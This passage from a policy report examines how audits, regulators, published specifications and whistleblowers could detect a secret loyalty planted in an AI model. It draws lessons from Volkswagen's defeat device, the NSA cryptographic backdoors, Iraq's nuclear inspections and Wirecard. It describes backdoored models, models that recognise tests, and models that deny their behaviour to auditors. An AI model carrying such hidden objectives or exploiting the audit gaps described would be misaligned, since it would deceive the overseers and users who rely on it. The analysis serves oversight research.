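Such an audit could lead the auditor to the loyalty indirectly. Suppose the company promises in its framework that two people will approve every change to the training data, and the executive's change has only one approval. If the company made 10,000 changes that year and the auditor checked a random 60, the chance of including that change would be 0.6%. A program that checked the approvals for every change would find it. But if a second manager had approved the change without understanding it, the records would look correct.

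The outcome of an audit also depends on what the company has promised in its framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification, including by insiders, but it need not include a specific rule about poisoned training data or a test for hidden loyalties. An auditor can therefore confirm that the company ran every safety test it promised without learning whether any of them could have detected a hidden loyalty.

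An investigation of the model starts from different evidence than a compliance audit does. The investigator might ask the model paired questions that differ only in who benefits, compare its checkpoints, or search the training data for conversations that favour the executive. The investigator could do all of this even if the company had kept its promises. The Illinois auditor has no clear right to do this work, because the law grants access only to what a compliance audit needs. An honest auditor could therefore certify that the developer in the invented case had complied, even though its model was disloyal.

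The review of internal controls may be the most useful part of the audit. It covers the authority the company gives to the senior staff who implement its safety rules. An auditor who found that one executive could bypass the approval process could recommend fixing this weakness, which makes a hidden loyalty possible.

Other governments are considering similar audits. According to DLA Piper (2026), two members of Congress have released a draft bill that would have the federal government license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers, and Virginia is studying the idea.

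### Governments that can examine the model

The EU law gives regulators more direct powers. The AI Office can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92 and order corrections under Article 93. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model, as the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reports. AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026* notes that the office can use its own staff or outside experts for an evaluation. Under the Omnibus, the office has sole authority over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One regulator can therefore examine both the model's weights and the instructions in the company's chatbot.

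In the invented case, the AI Office has the power to investigate but no obvious reason to use it. The published summary of training content would not help, because it describes the data only in general terms. A complaint, a tip from an employee or an odd pattern in the model's answers would give the office a lead. Even then, its evaluators would struggle, as other auditors do, to guess the principal and the conditions that activate the loyalty.

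Enforcement has only just begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face from a company blog post. If regulators can be late to learn of a public incident, they are unlikely to discover a hidden loyalty that has not caused an incident.

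US federal reviewers may see a model earlier. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Lawfare's October analysis says the order calls for access up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1.

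The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders don't know what the reviewers test, what access they get beyond ordinary use, or what would count as a failure. Thirty days is ten times as long as Apollo Research had with Astra. But in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, static black-box methods found nothing until the auditor knew the principal, and extra time alone would not identify the principal.

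### Published prompts, specifications and system cards

Developers also publish some documents voluntarily. Model specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, set out how the developer wants a model to behave. Developers also publish system cards, and some, including xAI, publish their system prompts.

If a company publishes its chatbot's system prompt, an outsider can give that prompt to the model through an API and compare the answers with the chatbot's. A consistent difference might indicate an unpublished instruction. But an outsider cannot confirm that every customer's conversation uses the published prompt. In the invented case, the loyalty is in the weights, so even a complete prompt could, like Grok's, show nothing.

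A published specification gives outsiders a standard to test against. If it requires equally good advice whoever benefits, they can ask the model to review two contracts that differ only in whether they come from the executive's company or a rival. Different answers would show that the model departs from the specification, but not whether someone deliberately made it do so. Outsiders also cannot verify that the developer trained the model on the published text and on nothing that contradicts it. In the invented case, publication would still make it harder for the executive to claim later that the slant was company policy.

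Outsiders can repeat some of the tests in a system card, as CAISI did with two published scores for GLM-5.2. They cannot see tests the company left out or check results from an early version it never released.

Under SB 53, a developer can use a system card as its transparency report, and the law's ban on false statements then covers the card's claims about catastrophic risk. The ban does not cover a false promise of political neutrality, although general consumer protection law might.

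### Employees who report what they know

The engineer could expose the loyalty without any technical search. Investigators who knew the principal's name and which data to examine could go straight to the evidence.

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who report either a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

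A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepares training data may not qualify, though SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else. The list of protected recipients also leaves out journalists and embedded evaluators. The slanted advice may not count as a catastrophic risk. The engineer would have a stronger case if the company's framework prohibited the tampering, because breaking the framework is itself a violation.

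Under the law, officers and directors see internal reports at least once a quarter, but the company need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it of wrongdoing. This exception would protect the engineer, who knows who gave the order. It might fail for a colleague who found suspicious training data but didn't know who was responsible, because the executive could then read the report and destroy the evidence.

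Illinois has similar protections and also lets employees report to its emergency management agency. New York's RAISE Act has no such protections, though it leaves rights under other laws intact. According to Yicai, the AI Office has opened a confidential reporting channel for people who work with AI providers, which might cover contractors as well as employees.

Whistleblowing is more likely when more people know the secret. If each accomplice has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 20% with one accomplice and 89% with ten. An executive who could have an AI agent do the work might need no accomplice. The engineer in the invented case also helped plant the loyalty, and protection from dismissal would not shield the engineer from prosecution.

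### Arguments over mandatory access

One argument for giving outsiders a legal right to examine models is that companies with something to hide are the least likely to invite them. The executive in the invented case might be able to block a voluntary evaluation or keep evaluators away from the altered data.

*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, summarises more technical arguments that some supporters made to the agency. One commenter wanted auditors to have the same access as a malicious actor who had stolen the model, and cited the New York Federal Reserve's practice of placing teams inside major banks. Another asked the government to mandate access at several levels of depth. Such a range would suit the search for hidden objectives, because auditors may need deeper access to find a narrow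 loyalty than to find open bias.

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest companies, because even a $5 million audit would take only 1% of the revenue of a developer that just met the states' threshold. The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify in Illinois at first, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. If the few people who can investigate models spend their time checking compliance documents, the audits could reduce the chance of finding a hidden objective.

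Besides the risk of leaks, access creates a privacy risk, because training data can contain personal details. NTIA suggests vetting researchers, monitoring their work and giving them access through controlled interfaces. These measures reduce the risks, but a company could also use them to obstruct an investigation. If it barred an auditor from taking notes, for instance, the auditor would struggle to compare thousands of training examples.

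The case against premature standards is strongest when those standards would mandate specific tests. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there is no accepted standard for finding hidden objectives. Lamerton and Roger's disloyal models could easily have passed a legally required audit that used a fixed set of black-box questions.

This is a weaker argument against requiring access. A law can give evaluators the right to inspect a model, its data and its records without prescribing their methods, and can require them to publish how often those methods detect planted loyalties and how often they wrongly flag clean models. New York could do some of this without new legislation, because the RAISE Act lets the state's AI office consider further reporting and publication requirements.

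## Outside scrutiny of emissions, cryptography, nuclear material and company accounts

The first legally required audits of AI developers are more than a year away. In other fields, outsiders have spent decades looking for what companies and governments were hiding, and the best-known cases show which kinds of scrutiny worked and how long they took.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car in the United States. For diesel cars, one of the hardest limits to meet is on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm people's health. Volkswagen had to submit results from a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. It also had to describe every part of the design that changes how the emissions controls work. Regulators therefore had test results from conditions Volkswagen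 knew in advance, and Volkswagen's own account of the software.

Volkswagen left the most important software out of that account. The company admitted, in a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice, that its engineers were working on a new diesel engine by 2006 when their supervisors realised it could not both meet the new American limits and attract enough buyers. The engineers wrote software that recognised the test's speed patterns, ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. Such software is a defeat device under American law. Some engineers objected that autumn, but a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those at a meeting, in effect, not to get caught.

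In 2012, engineers suspected that some cars were breaking down because they stayed in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They made the software better at recognising a test by having it check the steering wheel, which nobody turns in the laboratory.

The researchers who exposed the software weren't looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, planned to use cars sold in the United States to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low NOx emissions, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University. CAFEE proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) reported at a conference.

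For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on five routes in California. Two of the cars also went through the standard test in a state laboratory. The legal limit was about 0.04 grams of NOx per kilometre.

| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
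| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, about 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except on a mountain route, where it was about 10 times over |

Car A emitted roughly 27 to 64 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. The report identified the cars only by letter, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that A and B were Volkswagens.

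Thompson and colleagues could rule out some innocent explanations. They had scanned the cars' computers and found no fault codes. Cold starts usually increase NOx emissions, but only the laboratory test included one, so the road figures should have been lower. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. But it stayed below the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control set to 120 km/h, so a test limited to those conditions would have found nothing wrong.

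The measurements revealed a discrepancy but not its cause, which regulators took more than a year after the report to establish. California's regulator repeated the tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical problems. It also issued a software update that it described as an improvement but that helped the cars recognise a test. Regulators then threatened to withhold certificates for the 2016 models. On August 19, 2015, a Volkswagen employee ignored a script that supervisors had approved and told the regulators that the cars treated emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road. The company formally admitted using a defeat device on September 3, about nine years after its engineers designed it and more than two years after the first road tests.

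Even then, Volkswagen did not disclose everything. In March 2015, its subsidiary Audi had assured California that its larger diesel engines did not have the same problem, and the state approved them the next day. In November, Audi admitted that these engines also had undisclosed software. In all, about 590,000 cars in the United States had defeat devices, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, in addition to settlements with car owners.

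The European Commission's own research centre had already reported a similar gap in 2011, when it found that cars emitted much more NOx on the road than in the laboratory, and the Commission began work on a road test. The gap did not prove that anyone was cheating, because the old European laboratory test was mild and manufacturers had found permitted ways to do well on it. After the scandal, several governments retested diesel cars and found that nearly all recent models exceeded the limit on the road, some by more than ten times, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019). Someone had to examine the cars' software to find out which of them had defeat devices.

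In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how Volkswagen's defeat device recognised a test, without the manufacturers' help, then wrote a program to search other engines' software for the same logic. They report a potential defeat device in more than 400 of about 900 software versions, spanning eight years, and a different kind in Fiat Chrysler cars. In *10 years of Dieselgate*, Domke and Burger describe a decade of similar work on dozens of engine computers, in which suspicious logic often turned out to be what a court would call a defeat device.

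The new rules mostly made tests less predictable. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) told all manufacturers that it might test cars under any conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. The European Union added a compulsory test on public roads, required manufacturers to declare every strategy their software uses to control emissions, and let independent groups run official tests. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car had met a road limit of 168 milligrams per kilometre. Earlier cars built to the same generation of standards had averaged about 450. But the European Court of Auditors warns that manufacturers may now design cars for the road test, which excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C, and that few independent groups may be able to afford to run the tests.

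### Two suspicions about cryptographic standards

Cryptographic standards are published methods for protecting data, so outsiders can examine every step. But they may not know how the designers chose the fixed numbers in a method. In two cases, the US standards agency NIST published numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without a full explanation. Outsiders suspected a backdoor in both cases, and were almost certainly right about one and wrong about the other.

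Both standards use elliptic curves, which are sets of points that satisfy a certain kind of equation. Software can quickly multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to recover the number from the result.

Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST standardised in 2006, generates the random numbers that programs use to make encryption keys. It has two fixed points, P and Q, and keeps a secret number s as its internal state. If x( ) means the x-coordinate of a point, the generator computes at each step

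new state: s′ = x(sP)

output: x(s′Q), with the first 16 bits removed

Now suppose that someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. They take one output, try all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits and recover the point s′Q. Multiplying this by d gives

d(s′Q) = s′(dQ) = s′P

and the x-coordinate of s′P is the generator's next state. Comparing predictions with a little more output shows which of the 65,536 guesses was right. After that, they can predict everything the generator produces, including new encryption keys.

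Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing d, and they had no way to check, because finding d from P and Q would require solving the problem that makes elliptic-curve cryptography secure. But whoever chose the points could easily have picked Q and d first and calculated P from them. The standard stayed in place for six more years. RSA Security, whose software other companies built into their products, kept the generator as a default throughout.

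In September 2013 the New York Times reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden appeared to confirm the suspicion and to show that the generator was part of a wider NSA effort to weaken encryption. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in 2014 NIST removed it from its recommendations. Nobody has published d, so the proof is incomplete. But the danger of such a design became clearer in 2015, when the network equipment company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers established that someone had replaced Juniper's version of Q in 2012, which would have allowed whoever chose the new point to decrypt customers' traffic. NIST later adopted a more open process for developing standards, after outside advisers urged it to depend less on the NSA.

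The other case concerned the elliptic curves themselves, a set that NIST published in 2000 and that became some of the most widely used on the internet. Each curve came with a seed, a 160-bit number that a standard procedure scrambles to produce part of the curve's equation. The scrambling prevents designers from choosing the equation directly, but they could still try many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only they knew about. The NSA provided the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Critics asked why the agency had not used something nobody could suspect, such as the digits of pi.

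The best available account came from people who knew Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician associated with the seeds. They said he made the seeds by scrambling an English joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", then forgot the wording. Solinas died in 2023. That year, Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a prize to anyone who could find the original phrases.

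In October 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models found in under half an hour that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator available on many computers, and not from any such phrases. Someone had started the generator from the computer's clock, taken 20 bytes at a time as a possible seed, and rejected seeds that did not give a valid curve. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes an independent rewrite of the procedure that produced the same seeds. The clock settings run from May 1997 to April 1998. The match could hardly be luck, because even after a trillion wrong guesses, the chance of hitting a particular 160-bit seed by accident would be about 1 in 10^36.

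The finding also limits how much anyone could have manipulated the result. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2^26. Valsorda also allows for a choice among the first 16 suitable curves from each clock setting, which brings the total to about 2^30 options. The main published theory of how the NSA could have cheated required about 2^70 options. If 1 curve in 2^70 had a secret weakness, someone with 2^30 options would have about a 1 in a trillion chance of finding one. They could still have found a much more common weakness, but mathematicians outside the agency would have had to miss it in more than 25 years of study.

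The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. Valsorda's allowance of 16 curves per clock setting is meant to account for the skipped seeds.

The suspicion about the curves lasted for more than a quarter of a century before anyone could show it was unfounded. Robinson (2026) notes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that this kind of doubt "chips away at trust" in the systems that protect the internet. Valsorda had offered the bounty partly for this reason, although most specialists already trusted the curves.

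Until the leaks, outsiders had much the same evidence in both cases. The numbers were unexplained, and they came from an agency with a motive to weaken encryption. The generator had a more obvious place for a backdoor, but only information about how the NSA had chosen the numbers could settle either question. If the agency had written down the clock settings in 1997, anyone could have checked the seeds in minutes. If it had calculated P and Q by scrambling a public phrase, anyone could have repeated the calculation, and nobody could have known d. A refusal to explain the points would at least have given NIST a reason to reject them in 2006.

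A record written afterwards is weaker evidence, because a dishonest designer could try thousands of innocent-looking ways to produce a number, such as using the digits of pi or e or a well-known phrase, and document only the one that gave a useful result. To rule this out, the designer has to commit to the method in public before seeing what it produces.

### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected nuclear material in Iraq under an agreement like those it had with many other countries. Iraq declared what material it had and where, and inspectors counted and measured it to check that none was missing. They visited Tuwaitha, the main research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to look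 for an undeclared site.

The declarations were accurate about the fuel, but Iraq left out most of its nuclear work. It had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb since the early 1980s. It built large electromagnetic separators, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then largely abandoned, and also worked on centrifuges and the design of a weapon. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter routinely because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

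Routine inspections went on alongside Iraq's secret nuclear programme for about nine years without revealing it. There were some warnings, such as the seizure of parts suitable for nuclear detonators at London's Heathrow airport in March 1990. The whole programme was exposed only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. An Iraqi defector told American officials about the separators. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, and in July Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme. That September, inspectors found documents about the weapon design, and Iraqi forces held them in a Baghdad car park for four days, trying to get the papers back. Iraq released much more material in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

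The IAEA concluded that it had been checking whether countries' declarations were correct, but not whether they were complete. Its board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997 to correct this. A country that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including enrichment research that involves no nuclear material, uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces to collect dust, which a laboratory can test for tiny particles of enriched uranium. The host may cover equipment or restrict a route to protect commercial secrets, but it must give inspectors another way to resolve their question.

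The protocol binds only the roughly 140 countries that have brought it into force. Iran, which had applied it voluntarily, stopped in 2021. Broader inspections can also clear a suspected country. By March 2003, after more than three months of renewed inspections in Iraq, the IAEA had found no evidence that the country had revived its nuclear programme. Searches after the American-led invasion confirmed that it had not.

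### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments. In 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, and at its peak investors valued it at about €24 billion. The accounting firm EY audited its accounts for a decade and approved them every year through 2018.

Much of Wirecard's reported profit came from partner companies in Asia and the Middle East, which supposedly processed payments in places where Wirecard had no licence. The commissions were supposed to be in bank accounts that a trustee managed for Wirecard. Wirecard's auditor, EY, could see contracts, ledgers and letters confirming the balances. But according to the Financial Times, EY accepted confirmations from the trustee and Wirecard for several years without asking the bank in Singapore directly. Wirecard's books eventually showed €1.9 billion in cash that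 did not exist.

A German shareholders' association criticised Wirecard's accounts as early as 2008, and the Financial Times began publishing critical articles by Dan McCrum in 2015. The newspaper's strongest evidence came from Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, who had started an internal investigation after colleagues reported suspicious transactions. Gill left the company under pressure and took documents to journalists. The Financial Times published the allegations in January 2019.

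Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, responded by temporarily banning bets on a fall in Wirecard's share price. It also filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists, which prosecutors later dropped. In October 2019 the newspaper published more documents, and Wirecard hired another accounting firm, KPMG, for a special audit that it hoped would end the doubts. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm that the partners' transactions had taken place. It could report this without proving fraud, because it had asked for original evidence and had not received it.

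By then, the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020, both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents in its name were false. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later, more than five years after McCrum's first articles and about twelve years after the shareholders' complaint.

A 2021 German law gave BaFin direct powers to investigate company accounts, which a private body had previously checked first. It also increased auditors' liability and requires large listed companies to change their auditor at least every ten years. In 2023 the country's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years. After the reforms, companies still pay the firms that audit them. Illinois has also chosen to have AI developers pay their auditors.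 By contrast, the bank examiners that Amodei used as a model for embedded evaluators work for the regulator.

### How far the same methods would work on AI

Volkswagen's engineers could prepare for the laboratory test because they knew exactly what it would involve. A few road drives exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions because the cars broke the NOx limit on almost every kind of road. Researchers who build audits from real coding sessions are also testing under realistic conditions, but a hidden objective may appear far less often than excess NOx did, and a handful of varied conversations would then probably miss it.

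Emissions researchers also knew what to measure. They had a legal limit, an instrument that could measure NOx, and a laboratory figure for comparison. An auditor of a model often doesn't know which behaviour to look for. Volkswagen's software recognised a test from a few fixed signals, such as speed and steering wheel angle, while a model with evaluation awareness can pick up on almost anything in a test. Engineers don't have to program this ability, and they may not know which signals the model uses.

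Software was also easier to inspect in cars than in AI systems. The engine computer contained explicit rules, so Contag and colleagues could find the rule that recognised a test and search for it in hundreds of other versions. UC San Diego's article on their work, *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, quotes one of them, Kirill Levchenko, as saying that laboratory testing on rollers "is just not enough anymore". Backdoor scanners search language models in a similar way, but a broad secret loyalty may have no single rule for them to find.

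The Wirecard fraud collapsed when someone checked the company's account balances with the banks, whose records Wirecard could not alter. AI developers also leave records with other companies. A cloud provider knows how much computing power a customer used, and a data supplier knows which files it sold. An auditor could compare these with the developer's own provenance records and ask about any mismatch. A mismatch could reveal an undeclared training run or batch of data, but the auditor would still have to find out how it affected the model, because nobody outside the company keeps a record of the model's objectives.

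The outside records must also be independent in practice. EY received letters that appeared to come from independent parties, but they came through people who were part of the deception. An AI auditor who receives logs from the developer's staff is in a similar position, even if the logs carry another company's name.

Nuclear inspectors in Iraq failed because they looked only where Iraq had told them to look. AI auditors face the same risk when a developer chooses which models, checkpoints or training runs they can see. The Illinois audit, which checks a company against its own published framework, is closer to the old nuclear inspections than to the Additional Protocol. A law modelled on the protocol would require developers to list all their large training runs and internal models, and to let inspectors examine any of them at short notice.

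Such a law would be harder to enforce for AI than for uranium. Enrichment needs specialised equipment and usually leaves particles that inspectors can detect years later. Training a leading model from scratch also needs an enormous data centre, which is hard to hide. But to add a secret loyalty to an existing model, someone can fine-tune it on computers the company already uses for ordinary work, then delete the files, leaving no physical residue. If the logs also showed no trace of the tampering, even an inspector with access to every building would have only the model itself as evidence.

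Insiders helped expose every deliberate deception described here. A Volkswagen employee told regulators about the software against instructions, Snowden leaked documents, an Iraqi defector described the separators, and Gill went to journalists. In most of these cases, outsiders had already noticed something odd but needed an insider to establish the cause. Insiders did not come forward quickly, though. Volkswagen engineers objected internally in 2006 and again in later years, but no regulator heard about the software until 2015.

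This method works for AI only if a person knows about the hidden objective. If the objective arises by accident in training, no employee has anything to disclose. That leaves only the model to question, and it may deny its behaviour, as the AuditBench models did.

Suspicion can also do harm when it is wrong, as with the elliptic curves, or when the authorities treat it as an attack, as BaFin did. AI auditors are likely to raise many false suspicions, and they will rarely be able to settle one as conclusively as Valsorda did by rerunning a short program. They come closest when they reconstruct a backdoor's trigger, but a claim that a model is broadly loyal to someone could remain in dispute for years.

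### Deceptions that nobody exposed

These cases all came to light, so they can't show how often outside scrutiny fails. They also understate how long deceptions last. Suppose 100 companies each start a deception in the same year, and each has a 10% chance of exposure every year after that. After ten years, about 65 have been exposed, after an average of about 4.6 years. The average for all 100 will be about 10 years once every company has been exposed. Someone who studied only the first 65 would therefore think that scrutiny works about twice as fast as it does.

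Famous cases also leave out problems that were caught easily. If a routine inspection finds a problem in its first week, the company corrects it and few people hear about it. The record of scandals therefore makes routine inspection look worse than it is, and tends to make dramatic methods such as leaks look better by comparison. Nobody can tell from the scandals alone which of these distortions is larger.

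The search of engine software by Contag and colleagues provides rare evidence of what official tests can miss. They found potential defeat devices in software from as much as eight years of production, during which cars had been passing those tests. Their collection was not a random sample of cars, so 400 in 900 is not an estimate of how common cheating was. They could also search only for kinds of defeat device they already understood.
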